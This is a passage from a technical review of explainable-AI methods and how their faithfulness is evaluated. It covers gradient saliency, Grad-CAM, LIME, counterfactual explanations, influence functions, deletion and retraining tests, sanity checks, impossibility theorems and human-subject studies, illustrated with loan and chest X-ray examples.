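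Here *f*(*x*) is the model's score for the class of interest, such as pneumonia, *x*(*i*) is the brightness of pixel *i*, and the vertical bars mean the sign is ignored. In colour images, each pixel gets the largest of the values for its three colour channels. The paper used its maps to help separate objects from their backgrounds without training a model for that task. Neither this use nor the comparison with radiologists' outlines tests what the classifier relied on.

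*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses gradients further inside the model. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass many small pattern detectors over an image, layer by layer. The last of these layers produces a set of coarse grids, each of which records how strongly one detector responded at each position. Grad-CAM combines the grids as follows:

weight(*k*) = average over all positions of ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*A*(*k*, *p*)

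map(*p*) = max( 0, Σ weight(*k*) × *A*(*k*, *p*) )

*A*(*k*, *p*) is the response of detector *k* at position *p*, and the sum covers all the detectors. A detector has a large weight if stronger responses from it would raise the score for the class. The map is bright where detectors with large weights responded strongly, and the "max" removes negative values. Many networks reduce a 224 by 224 image to a 7 by 7 grid by this stage, so each cell of the map corresponds to a 32 by 32 block of pixels. On a chest X-ray, that block could easily contain both the metal token and part of a shoulder.

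Neither of these methods requires the user to choose a reference input, which makes them easy to run but leaves it unclear what comparison the colours represent. Grad-CAM users still have to choose a class and usually a layer. Researchers score both kinds of map with the same removal tests they use for other attributions.

### Local approximation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took another approach. Their method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the complex model, but only near the input that someone wants to explain. It first divides the input into readable pieces, such as the words of a document or patches of an image. It then creates thousands of variants by removing random pieces, runs the model on each, and looks for a formula that reproduces the results. It chooses the formula *g* that minimises

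Σ π(*z*) × [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′) ]² + Ω(*g*)

In this expression, *z* is one of the variants, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which pieces it contains. *f*(*z*) is the model's output and *g*(*z*′) is the formula's estimate of it, so the squared bracket is the formula's error. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to limit the formula to a fixed number of pieces. The weight π(*z*) makes errors on nearby variants count for more:

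π(*z*) = exp( −*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ² )

*D*(*x*, *z*) is the distance between the original input *x* and the variant, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The formula usually gives each piece a coefficient, and people treat the pieces with large coefficients as the important ones.

The two loan models show how much σ matters. If the neighbourhood is so wide that all four rows of the table count equally, the best linear formula gives each flaw a coefficient of ½ under both models, the same as its Shapley value. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that only the applicant and the two one-step changes count, the coefficients are both 0 under model A and both 1 under model B. The zeros correctly indicate that no single change would help under model A. But an applicant might also take them to mean that neither flaw matters, and the formula wrongly predicts that model A would refuse someone who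 had fixed both.

The standard proxy metric is local fidelity, which measures how closely the formula matches the model within the neighbourhood. In the wide version, the formula is off by exactly 0.25 on every row for both models. The two models therefore have the same fidelity score as well as the same coefficients, so an applicant who saw the score and the coefficients would still not know which kind of model had refused the loan.

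Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models whose important features they already knew. They trained simple classifiers of product reviews to use at most ten features for each review, then checked how many of those features LIME recovered. It consistently recovered more than 90%. This is good evidence that LIME can identify the features a model uses, at least when the model uses only a few, but weaker evidence about what would happen if those features changed. An explanation that named both flaws would get a perfect score on this test for both model A and model B.

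The user of LIME must also choose how to divide the input into pieces. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-tinted photographs as "retro", which no list of image patches could explain. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's random sampling adds uncertainty to its explanations, so a large coefficient may not be a reliable sign of importance.

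### Counterfactual explanations

The refused applicant wanted to know what to change, which is the question that counterfactual explanations address. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed searching for an altered input *x*′ that makes the following as small as possible:

λ × [ *f*(*x*′) − *y*′ ]² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the original input, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered input, and *y*′ is the output the person wants. The distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) measures the size of the change, and λ sets the importance of reaching the desired output. The search raises λ until *f*(*x*′) is close enough to *y*′.

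For the loan models, suppose *d* counts the flaws the applicant fixes. Model A then has one counterfactual explanation, in which the applicant fixes both flaws. Model B has two, since fixing either flaw would be enough.

In real data the features have different units, so the distance must somehow compare a change in income with a change in the number of missed payments. The paper suggests

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ | *x*(*k*) − *x*′(*k*) | / MAD(*k*)

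The sum is over all features. MAD(*k*), the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a person's value for feature *k* and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people vary a lot on that feature. Adding up absolute differences, rather than their squares, tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

The choice of distance can greatly change the advice. In the paper, a small network was trained to predict first-year law school grades from a student's race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. Counterfactuals then showed what would give particular students an average prediction. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. A distance that added up squared differences and ignored the units gave a grade average of 5.3, well above the top of the usual American scale, and an exam score of 28.9. The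 distance the paper suggests kept the grade average at 3.3 and raised the exam score to 33.5. Both answers also changed the student's race to white, which reveals that the model's output depends on race. However, the paper warns that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race is irrelevant.

The most common proxy metric is how often the proposed change alters the model's output. A method that keeps searching until this happens should do well on it, so researchers also measure how large the changes are and how closely the altered inputs resemble real ones. Resemblance is especially important for images, because a very similar search finds adversarial perturbations, which are changes that are almost invisible to people but make a classifier change its answer. These perturbations are small and count as counterfactuals, but they explain very little to the person looking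 at the image.

Even a realistic change can be bad advice. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), a credit model rejected an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100. The only change to this income that would have led to approval was a cut of at least 581. This accurately describes the model and would help a developer looking for faults, but the applicant should not act on it.

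### Training-example importance

Methods in this family try to identify which training examples made the model behave as it does, whereas the other families take the trained model as given. If the X-ray classifier wrongly flags a healthy patient, a developer might want to know whether a batch of emergency-room images in the training data was responsible. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for every example would take far too long.

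Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. A model's loss on an example, *L*, is a measure of its error, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss small. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test case would rise if training example *z* were missing:

change in loss ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

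The number of training examples is *n*. ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, a list of how fast that loss changes with each parameter, and ∇*L*(test) is the corresponding list for the test case. The symbol ᵀ means that the calculation multiplies the lists together to give a single number. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse. An example has more influence if the model fits it badly and the rest of the data does little to constrain the relevant parameters. A positive result means the example helped the model with the test case, and a negative one means it did harm.

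The derivation assumes that training has found the single set of parameters with the lowest loss. This is true of some simple models. When Koh and Liang removed examples from the training data of a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the effects of retraining. Neural networks don't meet the assumption. When Koh and Liang retrained a network, they started from its existing parameters, not from scratch.

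Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence functions in neural networks were often a poor guide to what would happen if someone removed an example and retrained from scratch. The estimates closely matched a different quantity, the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's parameters and its other predictions near their current values. This difference, rather than numerical error, explained most of the mismatch.

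Bae and colleagues argue that this is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. That seems right, since a developer cleaning up data needs only a list of examples to check. But it gives a poor answer to someone who asks what the classifier would have done if the hospital had never supplied its emergency-room images.

A method can also explain either one model or a training procedure. Training involves chance, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) notes that conventional methods predict how new models trained without a given example would behave on average. Its own scores concern a single training run, so it checks them by resuming that run from a saved point with the data in the same order. The difference matters to a developer who must explain a fault in the one model the hospital uses. The paper also found that the validity of the scores depended on how the model was trained.

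Because retraining takes a lot of compute, researchers have often judged these methods by whether they find deliberately corrupted examples. Another common proxy is the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and calculate how well the method's scores correlate with the actual results (*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, 2025). This is closer to the original question than most proxies, but it tests the effect of removing many examples at once, whereas a developer may care about one.

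Which method scores best also depends on the test. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks for language models and loses to them on others. BM25 is a simple baseline that an interpretability method should beat. It takes less compute and uses no information from inside the model.

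### Reading one method's output as another's

People often use the output of one family of methods to answer a question that belongs to another. Chen and colleagues call this cross-cluster adaptation. This may sometimes be useful, they say, but people tend to do it without checking whether the two calculations are alike in the ways that matter.

One of their two main cases is the use of SHAP values as the coefficients of a linear formula. Suppose a model adds 5 points of risk for every missed payment, and the average applicant has missed two. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with three missed payments gets a SHAP value of 5, one with two gets 0, and one with one gets −5. Another missed payment would add 5 points for any of them,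 but someone who read the SHAP values as coefficients would conclude that missed payments made no difference to the second applicant and that another one would lower the third applicant's risk.

The same mistake gives a wrong answer for the loan models. With coefficients of ½ and ½, the formula predicts that fixing one flaw will reduce the output from 1 to ½, but the output stays at 1 under model A and falls to 0 under model B.

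The confusion is understandable, because Lundberg and Lee also proved that fitting a linear formula, much as LIME does, can produce SHAP values. But that formula describes what happens as features switch between their actual and reference values, in every combination, whereas people normally read a coefficient as describing small changes around the applicant's actual values.

In the other case, people read gradients as importance. A gradient is a local approximation that describes only very small changes to the input. Suppose the X-ray classifier's output depends only on the brightness of the metal token, *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The output rises as 5*b* until it reaches 1 at a brightness of 0.2, and then stays there. If the token's brightness is 0.8, making it slightly brighter or darker has no effect, so the gradient is 0 and the saliency map leaves the token blank. But blacking out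 the token would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The gradient is correct, but a radiology department that used the map to check whether the classifier relies on the token would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

Chen and colleagues also discuss turning attributions into counterfactual explanations, for example by changing the most important features to their reference values, but warn that the result may be neither close to the original input nor realistic. American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and Cheon and colleagues report that lenders typically choose the features with the highest scores from methods such as SHAP and LIME. An applicant may likewise treat these reasons as a guide to what to change, but an accurate list could still include nothing the applicant can usefully change.

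Cheon and colleagues measured how often this happened with a model trained on home-equity loan data. Each explanation listed four features. For 77.3% of the refused applicants, SHAP's list contained no feature that could reverse the decision by changing alone, and LIME's contained none for 92.7%. Part of this was unavoidable, because no possible change would have helped 22.2% of the applicants and another 36.8% needed to change at least two features together. For the remaining 41.0%, changing one feature was enough. SHAP listed such a feature for just over half of them, and LIME did for about 18%.

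Cheon and colleagues propose a different score for this purpose: the proportion of feasible changes to a feature that would reverse the decision if nothing else changed independently. For the two loan models, each flaw scores 0 under model A and 1 under model B. The score distinguishes the models, but an applicant can't tell from the zeros that fixing both flaws would reverse the decision. Cheon and colleagues therefore suggest adding a warning when an applicant needs to make several changes together.

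## Does a good score show that an explanation is faithful?

The attributions for the two loan models were correct, but an applicant might draw the wrong conclusion from them. With a large neural network, it is hard to tell whether an explanation is even correct. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. If researchers already knew which features mattered to a model, they wouldn't need a method to estimate this.

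Researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, while only 11% included a user study.

### Deleting features

In a deletion test, such as comprehensiveness, the researcher removes the features that the explanation ranks highest, usually by painting those pixels black or an average colour. The researcher then treats a steep fall in the model's output or accuracy as evidence that the explanation found the features the model uses.

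However, the altered images differ from the training data. A classifier trained only on complete X-rays has not learned to treat a grey square as missing information, and may react to the square itself. Its accuracy could fall because the deleted pixels mattered or because it handles altered images badly.

Hooker and colleagues measured how much damaging an image lowers a classifier's accuracy, apart from the effect of the information lost. They used a standard classifier that correctly labelled 76.68% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to recognise the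 objects, so only about 13 points of the 76-point fall reflected lost information.

### Retraining without the features

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They applied an explanation method to every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. They did this for 18 variants of explanation methods on three image collections, replacing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks each time.

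Three common methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse: the plain gradient; integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients at points between a reference image and the actual image; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it calculates the gradient backwards through the network. An edge filter, which finds outlines in an image without using the model, did as well as these methods or better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random.

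ROAR deals with the unfamiliar images, but it no longer tests the original model. Suppose the hospital's classifier relies entirely on the metal token, although the lungs contain enough information to make the same predictions. A correct heat map highlights the token. When researchers remove the token and retrain, the new classifier learns to use the lungs, its accuracy hardly falls, and the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues recognised that features could be redundant in this way, and expected to detect it by removing more pixels until accuracy dropped sharply. But that would show what a new classifier could learn from the remaining pixels, and the hospital wants to know which pixels its existing classifier uses.

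Their own demonstration has a similar weakness. They generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which contained information about the correct label, and tested a deliberately bad ranking that put the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly as they deleted those 12 features without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They took this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features shared a source of random noise, and a model could use the 12 uninformative ones to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other 4. The original model's accuracy probably fell because it had been using those 12 features.

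### Better scores without better explanations

ROAR scores can also improve when an explanation gets worse. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heat maps from several methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model and may destroy some. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, though some improvements were small. Replacing each value in the map with the largest value nearby improved the score in 74 of the 81.

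The cause appears to be the shape of the deleted area. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps much more easily than one large hole. Networks retrained on bird photographs with a random 50% of the pixels deleted were right 71% of the time. When Song and colleagues instead deleted one randomly placed rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28%. Neither choice of pixels depended on the model. The same effect may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

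Song and colleagues also give a small counterexample. Suppose each input has two features, and only feature 1 is related to the correct label. Some models rely on feature 1 and others, mistakenly, on feature 2. A faithful explanation names the feature that each model uses. For the models that rely on feature 2, ROAR then deletes that feature, and the retrained model can still predict the label from feature 1. An explanation that names feature 1 for every model always makes ROAR delete the only feature related to the label, so it gets a better score, although it contains no information about any of the models.

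Scores that don't involve retraining can be manipulated in a different way. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly increased a language classifier's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. Their method works because these scores require running the model on fragments of text, which look different from complete texts and from each other. For example, suppose a classifier gives a complete film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Someone could train it to keep that output when given a few isolated words and to output 0 when given a text with gaps. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would then both be almost perfect, whichever words the explanation had highlighted.

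Hsia and colleagues could also raise scores as far as they liked on EVAL-X, a set of metrics intended to prevent an explanation from secretly encoding the classifier's answer. For example, an explanation could highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. Anyone who knew the code could tell the classifier's answer from the position of the highlight, but would learn nothing about how the classifier reached it.

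### Explaining networks with random weights

Another approach is to look for explanations that are clearly not about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a heat map can't help anyone find a network's faults if it barely changes when everything the network has learned is destroyed. They were partly prompted by how strikingly some heat maps resemble the output of an edge filter.

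In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. At each stage, they compared the new heat map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "teapot", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

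Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when the network was entirely random, and they still highlighted plausible parts of the image when the network was trained on shuffled labels. The result for integrated gradients depended on how one looked at the maps. In a picture of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. Someone inspecting the maps by eye could easily have missed this change.

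Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that the choice of images had affected the test's results. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only object in the image, so maps for a trained network and a random one might both highlight it and both be correct. They designed tasks in which the correct map for the trained network should differ from the random network's. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair according to the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test on tasks like these.

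Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise do extremely well on the test. Adebayo and colleagues had used several measures of similarity, including one called SSIM. One of the terms that SSIM multiplies together is

(2 × cov(*A*, *B*) + *c*) / (var(*A*) + var(*B*) + *c*)

where *A* and *B* are matching patches of the two maps, var is how much the values in a patch vary, cov is how closely the two patches vary together, and *c* is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so this term is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A noisy method can therefore score well because of its noise.

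Binder and colleagues also found that a faithful map should sometimes stay much the same after the randomisation. If the early layers of a network don't respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank in both cases. In a popular type of network with connections that skip over layers, randomising a single layer changed the outputs fairly little, so one would expect the explanations to be similar too.

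By this point, researchers had tested the same methods in several ways and got conflicting results:

| Method | Random weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | Deletion without retraining (Binder and colleagues) | Deletion with retraining (Hooker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passes | Much worse than guided backpropagation | No better than random |
| Integrated gradients | Outline remains, signs change | Much worse than guided backpropagation | No better than random |
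| Guided backpropagation | Fails | Best of the three | No better than random |

A developer would reject guided backpropagation based on the first column but choose it based on the second. The results may not apply to other kinds of data either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the randomisation tests on text and found that the conclusions from images did not directly apply.

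The randomisation test is still useful for ruling methods out. If a map doesn't change when the relevant part of the model does, it can't reveal a fault in that part. But a map can change for many reasons, so passing the test is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

### When explanations disagree

People who use these methods often get contradictory explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

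The interviewees expected the methods to agree on which features were most important, on their order, and on whether each raised or lowered the output. They mostly didn't expect the numbers to match, because they knew that LIME and SHAP produce different quantities. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these expectations. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. If each explanation lists five features and only two appear on both lists, the agreement is 2/5. Krishna and colleagues tested six methods on four datasets and found that the explanations often disagreed, across several types of model.

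They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The problem seems to have persisted. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge.

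Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. For the bright metal token, a gradient of zero and a large effect from blacking it out were both correct. Two faithful methods may therefore be unable to produce the matching top features that some interviewees wanted.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't establish that an explanation is correct. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. This could spare users some confusion, but it produces a new model and doesn't show which explanation of the old one was correct. Two methods can also agree because they share a flaw. For example, both might produce heat maps that highlight the edges in an image, whether or not the model relies on them.

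Even a single faithful method can give different results each time someone retrains the model. Suppose a lender's data include both annual income and monthly salary, which contain almost the same information. One training run might produce a model that uses annual income, and another an equally accurate model that uses monthly salary. A faithful ranking of the features must put annual income first for one model and monthly salary first for the other. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and free of ties when features overlap and equally good models use them differently.

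### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user could rely on an attribution to predict how a model would behave if an input changed slightly. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval, or a hospital might want to know whether altering a watermark's pixels would change the output.

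The theorems cover attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if it has Lundberg and Lee's property of local accuracy, where the reference output is the model's average output over the reference inputs. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

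There are also two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that some reference inputs lie outside the small range the user is asking about. The second is that the model belongs to a class flexible enough to include, for any behaviour within that range, models that behave that way there and follow various straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

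Now suppose the user wants to tell apart two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and has only the attribution to go on. Let *p* be the user's chance of being right in the worst case among models that rise, and *q* the chance in the worst case among models that fall. The main theorem is that, however the user interprets the attribution,

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

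Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has *p* = *q* = ½, which already adds up to 1, so the attribution can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

An invented example with one feature shows why. An applicant earns £30,000 and the reference income is £60,000. Two models give these probabilities of approval, with straight lines in between:

| Income | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
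| £25,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| £35,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| £60,000 (the reference) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the actual output minus the reference output, which is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 for both models. But a £5,000 raise would help the applicant under model C and hurt them under model D. If model C instead gave 0.1 at £60,000, the attribution would change to +0.3, even though the model's outputs for incomes near the applicant's would stay the same.

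The proof generalises this trick. Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model for any combination of behaviour near the actual input and attribution value, by changing the function outside the small range until its average over the reference inputs gives the chosen attribution. The argument extends to models with many features because linearity lets the other features have their own functions without affecting this one's attribution. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature.

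The theorem is about worst cases, so attributions could still work for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each, they trained ten networks, chose 20 examples, and varied individual features by up to 10% of their range in either direction to see how the output changed. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at finding the features the output was most sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

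The theorem doesn't apply to every question. The gradient always gives the right answer about small enough changes, and SHAP does too if the model is linear. Questions about the reference itself are also exempt. If an applicant asks how much lower their chance is than that of someone earning £60,000, the value of −0.3 is the exact answer. The theorem also concerns only users who have nothing but the attribution, so a developer can still use one to choose what to test next.

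Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. Suppose the output can't change faster than the pixel values do, and a user wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in a pixel can move the output by 1%. According to their formula, five random trials would detect this dependence for a single pixel about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For a watermark of ten pixels, a detection rate just over 90% would take roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features. The hospital could avoid most of these trials because it already suspects a particular mark and can swap the whole mark between images, as the COVID-19 researchers did.

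### Dead salmon and untrained networks

Neuroscientists once scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard statistical analysis of the time, they found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Feature attribution, causal analyses of a network's components and other popular methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

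Their experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read some piece of information from a model's internal activations. If a probe can tell from a language model's activations whether a film review is positive, researchers may conclude that the model has learned to represent sentiment. They usually compare the probe's accuracy with random guessing. Méloux and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of probes on 100 copies of the same network with random weights, and calculated

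*p* = (1 + *k*) / (100 + 1)

where *k* is the number of random networks on which the probe did at least as well as on the trained one. A small *p* means that the result would be surprising if training had made no difference.

The probes predicted sentiment from every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, much better than random guessing. But the results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks in any layer. When the probes were used to predict parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers of the trained network gave clearly better results than the random networks. A random network can do so well because the input words already contain much of the information, and it survives the random calculations.

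A third experiment gave a more positive result. It used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, another small language model. The vectors that represent words at the model's input already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, which suggests that training had added some geographical structure. Beating random layers is harder than beating guesses, but it still doesn't show that the model uses the information to produce an answer.

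Méloux and colleagues trace many false discoveries to a deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. In their example, two units inside a model, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests an explanation by switching off everything it leaves out. "The model works through A", "the model works through B" and "the model works through both" all pass perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are equally simple. Changing a unit's value settles the question. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the B-only explanation predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the A-only explanation, which leaves the one that includes both units.

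They therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first choose a set of questions about the model, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure of error. The error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = average over the questions *q* of *D*(model's answer to *q*, answer to *q* predicted from *e*)

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers would report how uncertain the estimate is, compare it with results from suitable random networks, and list all the explanations that fit equally well if there is more than one. The tests needn't cost much. With 20 random networks, *p* can already be as low as 0.048, and many of the comparisons require no retraining.

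Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they like. Their framework would make that choice visible, but someone still has to decide which questions matter. For the hospital, those are questions about scanner marks. They exclude exploratory research and studies of what people understand from the framework, because faithfulness to the model isn't the goal there. They argue that practical tests need the same precautions, since a benchmark of usefulness with no random comparison could also produce false positives like the one in the dead salmon study.

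### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further, arguing that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

One premise is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the original model in every case, it could replace that model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where. Another premise is that interpretable models are often as accurate as black-box models, or nearly so, especially when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income. If an interpretable model performs as well, a court or a lender has little reason to accept the risk of a misleading explanation.

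The two loan models show the appeal of this argument. An applicant who could read model A's rule, "refuse anyone with a low income or high debt", would see that their income and debt both had to change, which the SHAP values didn't show. Since the rule is the model itself, nobody would need a deletion test or a random network to check whether the explanation was faithful.

The premise about faithfulness is strongest against explanations that try to summarise a whole model. An explanation that answers a narrower question can be accurate without reproducing everything the model does. For example, swapping the left–right markers between two X-rays directly measures how much the markers affected the model's outputs for those images.

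Whether the premise about accuracy holds depends on the data. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but say that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern systems, including large language models. Post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for these systems. A regulator or hospital examining a company's model may also be unable to replace it.

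Chen and colleagues object that even when a readable model is available, its designers must still specify which question it answers. The formula that adds 5 points of risk for every missed payment shows what one more missed payment would do. But an applicant who asks why they scored worse than other people also needs those people's records. The formula also doesn't show which past customers' data led to the figure of 5, which someone investigating a fault might want to know.

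## Do explanations help people with the tasks they are meant for?

Even a completely faithful explanation, such as a loan model's whole formula, might not help anyone make better decisions. Only an experiment with people can show whether it does. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) counts how many researchers had run such an experiment.

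They searched Scopus, a database of research papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers on explainable, interpretable or transparent AI. They kept only the 253 whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each paper and judged 16 to be off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their explanations on people and 109 had not. Those 128 are 54% of the 237 papers, but only 0.7% of the original 18,254. Some of the 109 had compared explanations with labels that people had supplied, as the chest X-ray benchmark did with radiologists' outlines.

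The figure of 0.7% is probably too low. The search would have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text, and its list of phrases left out "user study", a very common name for such an experiment. The 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery, where Suh and colleagues accept that a broad test on people may be unnecessary. But they point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose figure for machine learning conferences was 11%, note that user studies are more common in research on human–computer interaction.

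Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked people whether something was explainable, or compared the new explanation with an obviously bad one with logical flaws or grammatical errors. Better experiments measure whether people who have an explanation do a task better than people who don't.

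### Predicting what the model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) noticed that earlier forward simulation tests, in which people predict a model's output, were often too easy. LIME's display includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees an input's explanation can read the answer from it. If the model is usually right, people can also do well by working out the correct label, without learning anything about the model.

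Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on inputs other than the ones they had explained, and chose the inputs so that the model was right half the time. The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

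Each student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In a counterfactual simulation, students also saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

The experiment compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor lists a few words or values that make the output almost certain. A "decision boundary" explanation changes the input step by step until the output changes, and a "prototype" explanation shows a similar example from the training data. The last kind combined LIME with the other three.

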